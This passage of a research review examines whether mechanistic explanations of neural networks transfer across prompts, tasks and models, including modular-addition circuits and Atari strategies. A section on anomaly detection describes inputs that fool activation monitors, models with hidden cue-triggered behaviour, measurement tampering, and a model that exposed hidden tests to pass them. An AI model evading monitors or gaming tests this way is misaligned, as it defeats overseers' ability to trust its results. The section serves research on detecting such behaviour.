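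In the largest model, the connections raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own condition and by 0.733 on the others. The ratio of the second gain to the first, called the efficiency, was 97% in this model and ranged from 81% to 97% across the five models. In every model except the smallest, when the internal state from another prompt was swapped in, the output followed that state at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the state came from the same band or another one.

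Bayat Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialisation and attribute it to redundancy. When several routes through a network can do the same job, a search that deletes connections one by one has to keep some and drop others, and small differences between prompts determine which. The toy XOR network described earlier has the same redundancy, but there the choice was between two circuits simple enough to write down.

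To check that the test could detect a difference, the team also built a case in which one existed. They trained ten small transformers on a task where the first token indicates which of two rules to follow, copying the answer from the prompt or recalling it from a memorised table. Seven learned both rules, and in six of these a separate experiment confirmed that the rules depended on different parts of the network. In those six, adding the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other, and the transfer efficiency was about −6%. Two circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their combined connections, compared with 21% for circuits for different rules.

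The result also depends on which connections are kept when a circuit is tested. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including connections that the search had deleted. In the largest Pythia model, the connections shared by all conditions reached only about 12% accuracy on their own. Keeping all outgoing connections of the same components raised accuracy by 85 percentage points. This practice can therefore make even a badly incomplete circuit look like a nearly full explanation.

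The comparison of connections by Rai and colleagues adds little evidence, because the median overlap was almost the same for pairs that transferred both ways (0.54) as for pairs that transferred one way (0.55). Even two circuits found on separate halves of the same data overlapped by only 0.58. The main evidence from Rai and colleagues is less vulnerable to this objection, because it measures faithfulness on the other variant, which is the kind of test that Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend. Rai and colleagues also changed the structure and content of the prompts, which is more likely to alter a network's computation than a change in word frequency is.

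Circuit size might also explain one-way transfer. In the largest Pythia model, circuits from rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on common words, but circuits from common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger. Size cannot explain the 86 one-way pairs, because Rai and colleagues gave every circuit in a model the same number of connections. However, their allowance for chance covers the choice of test prompts but not the possibility that a second search would have found a different circuit. In the copying task, repeating the search changed the connections but barely changed the accuracy. If that also holds for Rai and colleagues' tasks, the large shortfalls are real, but the smallest ones remain doubtful.

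### Prompts on which the described algorithm should fail

A mechanistic account usually consists of a set of components and a description of what they compute, and these can generalise differently. According to the description of the Mary-and-John circuit, the network discards any name that occurs twice and outputs the one that is left. If the text also mentions, between the trip to the store and John's gift, that Mary was on the phone, then both names occur twice and this rule does not determine an answer.

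Extra mentions of Mary do cause errors, as Wang and colleagues predicted, but GPT-2 small still ranked the right name first in more than three quarters of their sentences. On Rai and colleagues' variant, which used sentences like the one with the phone, GPT-2 small was right 68.4% of the time, well above the 50% expected from guessing between the two names, and Llama was right every time. So GPT-2 small must be using something beyond the stated rule.

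The circuit's components generalised better than the description did. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on ordinary sentences had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the sentences with two Marys, slightly above the 0.56 of the circuit found on those sentences. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani et al., 2024) had already tested the published circuit on prompts that break the assumptions of its algorithm, and found that it generalised surprisingly well. The network reused all of the circuit's components and added only some connections into them.

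The circuit covers more cases than anyone claimed for it, but the explanation doesn't account for them. A reader who trusted the algorithm would have predicted failure on these prompts and would usually have been wrong. The list of heads still applies, but it doesn't explain why the network succeeds. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, however, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed that the circuit can fail systematically on some kinds of harmless input. An average faithfulness score would hide such cases.

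### The same components in other tasks

If components do general jobs, such as copying a name or finding an earlier match, a network should use them for more than one task. The best-known evidence comes from Merullo and colleagues (2024), who compared the Mary-and-John task with questions about coloured objects in GPT-2 Medium, a larger version of GPT-2 small. The two circuits shared about 78% of their attention heads. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that this comparison counted whole heads and used a single circuit search per task. Two tasks can connect the same head differently. Rai and colleagues found that the circuits for addition and for boxes shared many connections, but the addition circuit was still useless on boxes.

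Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a more ambitious claim, about reasoning in general, in *From Outcome to Representation*. They looked for the parts of a model that help it reach correct answers over a whole written solution. They let the model solve problems, scored the final answers, and used those scores to estimate how much each internal component had contributed at every step. They then strengthened the highest-ranked components by multiplying their activations by a constant.

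Most of the experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small model specialised in mathematics. Switching off the top-ranked features reduced its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 63.0% to 28.8%, while switching off random features reduced it only to 59.8%. On general instructions, switching off the top-ranked features lowered the score by 1.3 points, less than switching off random ones did. The top-ranked features therefore matter far more for mathematics than for general instructions.

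Li and colleagues then took components found on MATH-500 and strengthened them while the model worked on other tasks. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 82.41% to 84.08%. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, it rose from 11.58% to 21.34%. Strengthening components found on HumanEval raised accuracy on commonsense questions from 21.14% to 22.72%.

The coding gain is large in relative terms, but HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the model went from solving 19 to solving 35. A model that solves so few problems may be failing for reasons that have little to do with reasoning, such as ending its program too early, and strengthening some components could help with those too. Rival methods for choosing components reached between 12.80% and 15.24% (21 to 25 problems), so some of the gain may not depend on finding the right ones. The experiment shows that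 the components influence both tasks, but strengthening a shared signal can help two tasks that use it differently. To show that the same account explains both, the team would have to describe what the components compute in mathematics and then test that description on code.

*Extrapolation by Association* (Cai, Lee and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to showing a shared computation. It studies length generalisation, which means succeeding on longer inputs than those in training. Cai, Lee and colleagues trained small transformers, with six layers of six attention heads, on pairs or groups of related tasks. In one case, they trained networks on additions of up to 16 digits together with subtractions of up to 32 digits. These networks could often add numbers of up to about 32 digits, whereas networks trained on addition alone failed soon after 16.

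In a control experiment, the second task used the same format as addition but only required copying the first number. The model did not gain the ability to add longer numbers, so exposure to long inputs was not enough. The same pattern held for text operations. For mazes, two ways of tracing a path each helped the other.

To look for a shared mechanism, Cai and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average and recorded how much accuracy fell on each task, which gave every task a map of 36 numbers, one per head. During training, the two maps tended to be more alike when the model was doing well on the longer addition problems. The control tasks showed no such relation. A second measure, which compared where the heads attended, tracked performance in the arithmetic tasks but not in the text tasks.

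These results are correlations, so sharing heads may cause the longer range, or both may follow from something else that the network learns. A more direct experiment would force two tasks to use separate heads and test whether the longer range disappears. The results also varied noticeably across five networks that differed only in their starting weights, and a single network's accuracy on 17 to 32 digits rose and fell during training. Still, it is unusual for internal evidence to concern the limit of a success, here the length at which the network stops being right.

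### Predicting where success will stop

Most people want an explanation to provide that limit. A description of the mechanism should let them predict which inputs the model will get wrong, as the copyright tag explanation did for the horse classifier.

For arithmetic, the mechanism suggests that there will be no clean boundary between the inputs where an explanation holds and those where it fails. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2025) examined individual neurons in several language models that could do simple sums. Many of the important neurons responded to a plain numerical pattern, such as one of the numbers falling within a certain range, and raised the scores of answers that fit the pattern. No single neuron solved the problem, but together they accounted for most of the models' accuracy. The team calls this a "bag of heuristics", rather than a single algorithm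 that works for all numbers. The two-part account of Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition is broadly similar.

If that is right, errors should appear wherever too few of the heuristics point to the correct answer, which may not follow a clean boundary such as "fails above 100". The good transfer that Rai and colleagues found for addition is consistent with this. Their variants changed the wording and sometimes added a third number, but every number and answer had to be a single token, the unit in which the model reads text. The same heuristics could work for all those phrasings and still be useless for twenty-digit sums. A circuit can therefore transfer perfectly between the tested versions of a task even if the model fails on versions just outside them.

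*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang et al., 2025) tested more directly whether knowing a mechanism helps to predict errors. Huang and colleagues started with tasks for which they could identify the intermediate values a model computes on the way to an answer. They then tried to predict whether the model would answer each new input correctly. "Out-of-distribution" inputs differ systematically from the ones used to build the predictor.

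There are two ways to use the account to predict whether the model's answer on a given input is correct. *Counterfactual simulation* uses patching to check whether the model is using the intermediate value on that input. In the Mary-and-John task, for example, one could swap in the position of the repeated name from another sentence and see whether the answer changes as it should if the account is right. If it doesn't, the model is probably not following its usual method, and its answer deserves less trust. *Value probing* takes less computation. It reads the intermediate value from the activations, without changing them, and bases the prediction on that value.

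Both methods predicted correctness well on familiar inputs. On unfamiliar inputs, they did better than predictors that used internal features without regard to their causal role. This result is among the most useful for this section's question because it tests the account on inputs that played no part in finding it. However, both methods require someone to find the mechanism first, and the tasks had intermediate values that people could name. The methods also predict correctness for one input at a time, so they can flag a hard case when the model meets it but don't show beforehand which cases will be hard.

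Huang and colleagues checked whether the usual mechanism was present in order to predict success. One can also start with a correct answer and check whether the usual mechanism produced it, since a different one may have.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

That second question is the idea behind *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which Christiano (2022) proposed in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection and ELK* as part of the Alignment Research Center's work. The center is a nonprofit unrelated to ARC Prize. His standard example is a vault with a diamond inside and a camera pointed at it. An AI system predicts what the camera will show after a given plan. For ordinary plans, it predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there. For some unusual plan, it might predict the same picture because a thief will have put a photograph in front of the lens. That prediction would be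 just as accurate, but the system would have made it for a different reason.

People first collect inputs on which they trust that the model's success is genuine, then look for an explanation of why it does well on them. For each new success, they ask whether the same explanation covers it. One way to check is to patch everything the explanation treats as irrelevant. If the model still succeeds, the success probably has the usual cause. Otherwise, something else was responsible, and a person should look at the case.

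The main attraction of an anomaly detector is that nobody needs to know in advance what the bad reason would look like. It would only need a good account of how the model passes tests honestly, whereas a filter for known tricks would have needed someone to think of code that exposes hidden tests before GPT-5.6 Sol tried it.

Nobody has such an account for a large model, so researchers have mostly recorded the model's activations on trusted inputs instead, summarised them statistically, and flagged new inputs whose activations look unusual. This is a weaker test, because activations can look familiar even when the model reaches its answer for a different reason.

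*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger et al., 2023) introduces four text datasets for a closely related problem. In each, several measurements indicate that a desired outcome has occurred, and the detector has to determine whether it really has or whether someone has tampered with the measurements. The paper's techniques beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fall short of the best achievable performance.

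In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston and colleagues (2025) used models trained to answer differently depending on a cue in the prompt, such as the name of the person asking. They tested detectors that used many kinds of internal features and many ways of scoring how unusual those features were. Some detectors separated normal and quirky behaviour very well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. This is a problem in practice, because someone who doesn't know what quirk a model has cannot tell which detector would catch it.

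Detectors can also be fooled deliberately. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey and colleagues (2024) searched for inputs that produce harmful answers while keeping the activations inconspicuous. These inputs defeated several kinds of monitor, including ones that look for unusual activations. On a more complex task, writing database queries, hiding the activations also made the model perform worse. Concealment may therefore reduce performance, but a defender cannot count on the reduction being large enough to stop an attack. The attacks worked against detectors that use statistical substitutes for an explanation of the mechanism, and we don't yet know whether a detector based on a real explanation would be harder to fool.

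The results on circuits point to two further difficulties, even for a detector that has a proper explanation. The first is false alarms. An explanation built on sentences with names might not cover sentences about Person X and Person Y, so the detector would flag a harmless change of label. A detector that compared circuits connection by connection could also flag rare words in the copying task, even though the computation is the same.

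Widening the set of trusted inputs would reduce such alarms but make the second difficulty worse. If a few of the trusted successes came from unnoticed cheating, the search for an explanation could return a single circuit that covers both the honest method and the cheating, just as it returned one circuit for both addition and boxes. The circuit's faithfulness would be high, and later cheating of the same kind would count as normal.

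## Does an account of one trained model hold for others?

Researchers found the Mary-and-John circuit in one trained network, OpenAI's GPT-2 small. Training with a different *seed*, the random starting point, would have produced different weights and perhaps a different circuit. Few researchers can afford to train large language models repeatedly, so much of the evidence comes from small networks that learn modular addition, in which totals wrap around like hours on a clock (10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12).

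### A trigonometric way to add

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network memorised these pairs first. It began to answer nearly all the others correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training pairs. Researchers call this late jump in accuracy *grokking*.

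The team then worked out how the network adds:

1. It places each number on several circles. On the circle with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/113, so counting from 0 to 112 goes round the circle k times. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle.
2. It combines the positions of a and b into the position of a + b, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
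3. It gives each candidate answer c a score, the sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) over its frequencies, and picks the highest.

The main network relied on the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For the inputs 50 and 80, the sum is 130, which is 17 modulo 113. When c = 17, the difference 130 − 17 is 113, so the angle at every frequency is a whole number of turns and every cosine is 1. If all five frequencies count equally, 17 scores 5. Its neighbour 18 scores about −2.0, and the highest-scoring wrong answers, 1 and 33, score about 2.6.

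A single frequency would be much less reliable. On the circle for k = 14, a step of 8 goes almost exactly once round, so 9 and 25, each 8 away from the right answer, would score 0.998 against 1 for the right answer. The circles for the other frequencies separate these wrong answers from the right one.

This formula, with a fitted weight for each frequency, explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Replacing the network's scores with the formula's reduced the error on pairs left out of training. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. The team could test every pair, so the remaining question is whether the account holds for other networks. Nanda and colleagues report broadly consistent results for different numbers of layers, amounts of training data and prime moduli.

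### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59 and named the algorithm above the *clock*. They then trained networks with a small change, replacing learned attention with constant, uniform attention. These networks still added perfectly and usually still placed the numbers on circles, but seemed to use a second algorithm, the *pizza*.

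The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two numbers on the circle. On a twelve-hour face, 2 + 4, 1 + 5 and 8 + 10 all make 6, and their midpoints all lie on the line from 3 to 9. Each total has its own line, so the network can identify the total from the line nearest the midpoint. The method fails when the numbers are opposite each other, because pairs with different totals, such as 12 and 6 or 1 and 7, all have their midpoint at the centre of the face. With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite ones still give a weak signal.

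The two algorithms therefore predict different scores. Writing w for 2πk/59:

clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is 1 when a equals b and close to 0 when they are nearly opposite. Zhong and colleagues reduced a network with constant attention to one circle at a time. The pizza formula then explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

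They also compared this network, which had constant attention, with one that had ordinary attention. They measured how little the right answer's score depends on a − b, on a scale from 0 to 1, and got 0.17 for constant attention and 0.85 for ordinary attention. They also measured how similarly the output responds to small changes in either number, and got 99% for constant attention and 33% for ordinary attention. The clock formula does not have this symmetry.

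Their explanation is that the clock algorithm needs to multiply its inputs, which attention can do, whereas the pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which ordinary neurons compute easily. When they blended the two kinds of attention, networks switched from pizza to clock as the share of learned attention rose, and wider networks needed a larger share to switch. Some networks appeared to use both algorithms on different circles.

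Many networks fitted neither the clock nor the pizza description. Of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy, only 34% passed a strict test for circular number representations, and among networks with two to four layers the share was 6% to 12%. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. The test covers only the four strongest components of the representation, so some networks that failed it may have had circles in weaker ones. Even so, the clock and pizza accounts had been checked on only a minority of the networks that could do the task.

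### One template for the variants

Modular addition is a group operation. A *group* is a set of operations in which doing one after another is always equivalent to a single operation in the set, and each operation can be undone. Shuffles of five cards form a group, and a network can learn to output the single shuffle equivalent to two in a row. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) used such tasks to study *universality*, the hypothesis that networks trained on similar tasks develop similar mechanisms.

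The best source on what followed is a party to the dispute, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. By their account, Chughtai and colleagues generalised the clock. Each shuffle becomes a matrix, as a rotation does, and the network multiplies matrices. Stander and colleagues (2024) then examined networks trained on shuffles under the same conditions and found circuits based on *cosets*. One coset, for example, contains all the shuffles that send the top card to third place. Since the training conditions matched, at least part of the disagreement is probably about how to read the networks. (Researchers have since turned some accounts of group-operation networks into proofs about accuracy, which is a stricter test.)

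McCracken and colleagues argue that networks for modular addition all follow one template, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem shows how to recover a number from its remainders. For example, if a number between 0 and 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the possibilities to one coset, the set of numbers that leave that remainder, and the two cosets have only one member in common in this range.

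A prime such as 113 has no factors besides 1 and itself, but each frequency still narrows the possibilities approximately. In the network described above, frequency 14 barely separates 17 from 9 and 25, and frequency 35 barely separates it from 59 and 88. Only 17 belongs to both groups. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an *approximate coset*. In their template, a network uses a few frequencies, and its neurons respond to approximate cosets that contain the answer.

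They also prove how many frequencies are enough. Suppose a network adds up m cosines with randomly chosen frequencies for a modulus n. The right answer beats every rival by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, whenever

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For n = 113, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.2, six frequencies suffice, and nine suffice for a modulus ten times as large. The number of frequencies in trained networks did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, for clock networks, pizza networks and plain networks without attention. In most settings, McCracken and colleagues could also replace the first-layer neurons with simple sine waves without losing accuracy.

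Plain networks with a single layer of neurons and no learned representation of the numbers were the one clear exception, using all of the roughly n/2 available frequencies. Adding a layer or a learned representation cut this to a handful, and the team doesn't know why. The link to shuffles is also weaker than the rest, because it relies on the coset circuits that Stander and colleagues reported and on exact cosets being a special case of approximate ones. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that the account extends to all groups, but they did not test the groups in between.

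The clock and the pizza could still be two different ways of implementing the template. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up paper with several of the same authors, claims that the networks hardly differ even in how they implement it. The team studied all the neurons with the same frequency together instead of one at a time. They downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained and looked at the inputs to the first layer of neurons after attention. In both networks, these inputs formed the same flat disc, with more than 99% of the variation in two dimensions. The pizza algorithm predicts this shape.

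Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then trained hundreds of networks and recorded which pair of numbers activated each neuron most. The distributions for the two attention types were very close, though not identical. A fourth design, which receives the two numbers side by side instead of added together, gave a clearly different distribution and a doughnut-shaped surface instead of the disc, so the method can detect a difference when there is one. The researchers conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

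That conclusion seems too strong, because a shared disc in the first layer does not explain why the outputs behaved so differently.

Zhong and colleagues cut each of their two networks down to a single circle. The pizza network's accuracy then fell to zero at particular distances between the inputs, while the clock network's accuracy did not depend on the distance.

How far two of these networks agree therefore depends on the level of description:

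| Level | Clock and pizza networks compared |
|---|---|
| Answers | Identical, since both add perfectly |
| Template | The same: a few frequencies, each narrowing down the answer |
| Layout of the numbers | Circles in both, but only because the comparison left out networks without circles |
| First layer of neurons | Nearly the same disc |
| Score of the right answer | Depends strongly on the distance between the inputs only in the pizza network |
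| Choice of frequencies | Varies from network to network |

### What could match in two language models

Language models have no agreed formula to compare, so researchers first have to decide what counts as a match. Trott borrows an idea from neurophysiology, where scientists classify cells by several properties at once, and proposes five ways in which mechanisms in two models might correspond:

| Correspondence | What the two models would share |
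|---|---|
| Functional | Components that do the same job |
| Developmental | The stage of training at which those components appear |
| Positional | The layer, or the relative depth, where they sit |
| Relational | Their connections to other components |
| Configurational | The region of weight space or activation space they occupy |

Trott thinks that only the first is strictly necessary and that the others add confidence. Induction heads, which appear in the Mary-and-John circuit, do well on the first four. They occur in models of many sizes, form at similar times, tend to be at similar relative depths, and by definition work with previous-token heads.

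Trott then studied what he calls 1-back heads, which attend to the token immediately before the current one. They resemble the previous-token heads of the Mary-and-John circuit. He used nine seeds for each of four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million weights, and measured the heads' attention on ten English stories at 16 points during training.

The heads appeared at about the same time in every model, after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. Their growth curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same model size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and more strongly. The heads' position was much less consistent. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others.

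The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because any two curves that rise once at about the same time will correlate strongly. The shared timing is still informative, but Trott measured only where the heads attend. He did not test whether they do the same job in each model, the only correspondence he considers necessary.

### Moving a circuit to a larger model

A written line of reasoning can transfer between models unchanged, but a circuit has to be translated because the two models have different components. In *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tried to learn this translation. They started with scores for how much each attention head and MLP layer in a small model matters for a task, then used a learned matrix to convert them into scores for a larger model's components.

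To train the matrix, they patched the larger model's components with activations from an altered prompt, replacing more of a component's activation when its score was lower. They adjusted the matrix to keep the output close to normal while preserving as few components as possible. In the hardest test, they trained the matrix on all tasks except one, then used it to predict the circuit for the remaining task.

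The table gives the results of this test, averaged over tasks. Each score is the circuit's average faithfulness across a range of sizes. A random, untrained matrix scored about 0.25. "Direct" means that the team scored the larger model's own components, using the same method as for the small model.

| From → to | Direct | Transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1B → 3B | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3, 1B → 8B | 0.73 | 0.46 |
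| Llama-3, 3B → 8B | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B → 1.5B | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5B → 3B | 0.87 | 0.31 |
| GPT-2, small → medium | 0.45 | 0.21 |

In the first row, the transferred circuits beat the direct ones mainly because the direct method did badly. On addition, the direct method scored 0.26, hardly better than the untrained matrix, while the transferred circuit scored 0.51. Where the direct method worked, transfer did about as well or worse. The scores were 0.47 direct and 0.48 transferred on multiple-choice questions, and 0.48 direct and 0.38 transferred on a set of harder science questions.

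The failures to transfer are clearer. On the Mary-and-John task, the direct circuit in GPT-2 medium scored 1.42, while the circuit transferred from GPT-2 small scored 0.25, no better than chance. For Qwen-2.5, Shao and colleagues report that their best transfer from the smallest model to the next recovered 28% of the direct score on multiple-choice questions (0.30 out of 1.07). They did not subtract the 0.25 that an untrained matrix achieves. Subtracting it from both scores lowers the recovery to about 6%.

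Some of the transfer between the two smaller Llama models seems real. Shuffling the small model's scores before converting them brought most tasks back close to 0.25, so the result depended on which components had been important in the small model. On easier science questions, however, the shuffled scores still gave 0.40, compared with 0.47 for the real ones, probably because the matrix had learned which parts of the larger model are useful in general. Matching layers by relative depth alone scored 0.25 on every task, which fits Trott's finding that position is a poor guide.

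A transfer may fail because the translation was bad, so failure doesn't prove that two models use different mechanisms. A successful transfer, like other patching results, shows which components matter but not what they compute. Tigges and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence of shared computation. Shao and colleagues report that the 2024 study found similar algorithms across training stages and model sizes, even though the specific components varied.

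### Favoured by training, or loosely described?

Accounts of different models can agree because training pushes the models towards the same mechanism, or because the accounts are loose enough to fit many mechanisms.

The first explanation is plausible where the task rewards a particular solution. Knowing the previous token helps a model predict the next one, which would explain why every Pythia model developed attention heads for it. The choice of frequencies in modular addition also fits this explanation. With a prime modulus, relabelling the numbers can turn any frequency into any other, so no frequency suits the task better than another. With modulus 66, some frequencies divide the numbers into exact cosets, and McCracken and colleagues found that networks of every design tended to use those.

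But looseness is also a problem. McCracken and colleagues' definition allows an approximate coset to be as large as the full set of numbers, so finding that a neuron responds to one rules out little. The sine waves and the number of frequencies are the more informative parts of their account. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count the disc and the doughnut as one family because the disc is a flattened projection of the doughnut. The geometry is correct, but this grouping counts two networks as agreeing even when their own measure separates them.

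When Shao and colleagues replaced the matrix with a more flexible, nonlinear translation, the average score rose from 0.38 to 0.50 on tasks seen in training but fell from 0.44 to 0.32 on unseen tasks. The added flexibility improved the fit to known cases but made the translation generalise less well, much as an arbitrarily complex map can match any algorithm to any network.

Predicting details of a new network before anyone looks inside it can separate the two explanations, because a loose description does not predict them. The logarithmic growth in the number of frequencies is one such detail. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) derives another, for multiplication modulo a prime. Every non-zero number is then a power of some number g, and multiplying two powers adds their exponents, so the numbers should lie on a circle in order of exponent. Modulo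 7 with g = 3, that order is 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5. A network that multiplied correctly with the numbers in an unrelated order would count against the prediction.

An account of two models should also predict how each of them goes wrong. The shared template for modular addition can't do this alone, because it doesn't predict that a damaged pizza network will fail on nearly opposite numbers. A researcher can treat the two kinds of network as the same when explaining why networks learn to add, but not when predicting their errors. Trott's study and the circuit transfers did not test predictions about language models' errors, so they are stronger evidence of shared timing and, in some pairs, shared locations than of a shared explanation of success.

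## Does a strategy or a written line of reasoning work when it is replayed elsewhere?

Unlike a circuit, a list of moves can go to a new place unchanged, but the Tower of Hanoi shows how little that may achieve. In this puzzle, a stack of disks sits on peg A with the largest at the bottom. The player moves one disk at a time, may never put a larger disk on a smaller one, and has to bring the whole stack to peg C with the help of a spare peg, B. Seven moves solve it for three disks:

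A→C, A→B, C→B, A→C, B→A, B→C, A→C

Anyone can check the list of seven moves by replaying it. With two disks, however, it fails at the fourth move because peg A is already empty. With four disks, all seven moves are legal, but they leave the three smaller disks on C and the largest on A.

A rule works better. The rule for moving n disks to another peg is to move the top n − 1 disks to the spare peg, move the largest disk to its destination, and then move the n − 1 disks on top of it. Moving n − 1 disks is the same puzzle with one disk fewer, so the same rule applies until only one disk is left to move.

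We can prove by induction that this always works. A single disk can move straight to the destination. Suppose the rule works for n − 1 disks, whichever pegs they have to move between. The largest disk can stay put while the others move to the spare peg, since any of them may rest on it. The destination is then free, so the largest disk can move there, and the others can follow. The rule therefore works for n disks, and so for every number of disks. The same reasoning shows that n disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

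Replaying the rule could not establish that it works for every number of disks. Running it for each number from 1 to 20 takes more than two million moves, and a faulty program that breaks at 21 disks would still pass every test. You also can't tell from a success which kind of strategy produced it, because the seven moves look the same whether the player memorised them or worked them out from the rule.

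### Memorised moves in Atari games

For several years, a program could score well on a popular test of AI systems by replaying a memorised sequence of actions. The test, the Arcade Learning Environment, lets a program play dozens of games for the Atari 2600, a console with no source of randomness. Each game starts in the same state, and the same actions always have the same result. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes an algorithm called the Brute that exploits this. It records every sequence of actions it has tried and follows the best one so far, occasionally inserting a random action to look for a better one. In a 2015 evaluation, the Brute outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

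Their remedy was *sticky actions*. At every step, the game repeats the player's previous action with probability ς = 0.25 and otherwise carries out the action the player has just chosen. The table compares the Brute with DQN, a neural network that chooses each action from the latest screen images. The scores are averages over the last 100 games of training.

| Game | Brute, no randomness | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no randomness | DQN, sticky actions |
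|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute beat DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders only when the games were predictable. It trained afresh under sticky actions, so even its low scores there are probably higher than it would get by replaying the action list from the predictable games. Under sticky actions, each change of action has a 0.75 chance of taking effect on time. If a list changes its action 100 times, the chance that every change takes effect on time is 0.75¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 10 trillion.

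To expose a memorised list of actions, randomness has to continue during the run, because a fixed list can't respond to changes. Other researchers had started each game after a random number of idle steps, or from a position picked at random from a human's game. Machado and colleagues point out that the game is still predictable from then on, and that methods like the Brute still do well. A program can store a separate list for each starting point.

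Sticky actions have since become the default in other software, including the research framework *Dopamine* (2018). In Dopamine's tests, they usually lowered scores somewhat without changing which of two learning methods scored higher.

### From a trajectory to a policy

A fixed list can still be a good starting point. The game Montezuma's Revenge gives so few points early on that most learning methods rarely found a reward to learn from. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) addressed this with a method called Go-Explore, which separates searching for a solution from making it reliable.

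In the first phase, the program keeps an archive of situations it has reached, with similar-looking screens grouped together. It picks a situation, restores the game to that state, takes random actions from there, and adds any new situations to the archive, along with the actions that led to them. This produces a high-scoring *trajectory*, a fixed list of actions like the Brute's.

The second phase uses such trajectories as demonstrations to train a *policy*, a network that chooses each action from what is on the screen. Training starts near the end of a demonstration, where little can go wrong, and moves the starting point back as the policy improves. The games have sticky actions during this phase and in the final test.

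| Game | Average human | Best earlier method | Trajectory | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 11,618 | 24,758 | 43,791 |
| Centipede | 12,017 | 10,166 | 613,815 | 1,422,628 |
| Pitfall | 6,463 | 0 | 6,945 | 6,954 |
| Gravitar | 3,351 | 3,906 | 13,385 | 7,588 |
| Venture | 1,187 | 1,916 | 3,074 | 2,281 |

The team trained policies this way for eleven games. The policy outscored the trajectory in seven, equalled it in one and fell short in three, including Gravitar and Venture. Some policies did better partly because training is better than random search at collecting small extra rewards, and partly because each policy learned from ten trajectories and could follow the best of them. *Go-Explore* (2019), an earlier version of the work, shows a training run on Montezuma's Revenge that failed with one demonstration and another that succeeded with ten. For that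 version, the team also had to discard trajectories that inflated the score by triggering a little-known bug in the game, since a policy might have learned to copy them.

A policy can also keep playing after the list of actions it learned from ends. When Ecoffet and colleagues gave the search extra information, such as the number of the current room, the policies averaged 1,731,645 points on Montezuma's Revenge, above the human record of 1.2 million. The usual time limit then held down their scores. Without it, one policy frequently passed 40 million points, in runs equivalent to about 58 hours of continuous play.

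These scores show that the policies cope with disturbances in the game they were trained on. They are not evidence about how the policies would do in a game with different rooms or rules, because sticky actions change the course of a run, not the task.

### One plan or a plan for every problem

Researchers in automated planning distinguish more formally between solving one problem and solving a family of them. A planning problem consists of some objects, a starting state and a goal. Each action has preconditions, facts that must be true or false before it, and effects, which add some facts and delete others. If s is the set of facts that are true now, the state after an action is

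s′ = (s without the deleted facts) together with the added facts

Checking a plan is then mechanical. Starting from the initial state, the checker confirms that each action's preconditions hold and updates the facts. After the last action, it checks whether the goal is true. This is the formal version of replaying the seven Hanoi moves, and the work grows only with the length of the plan.

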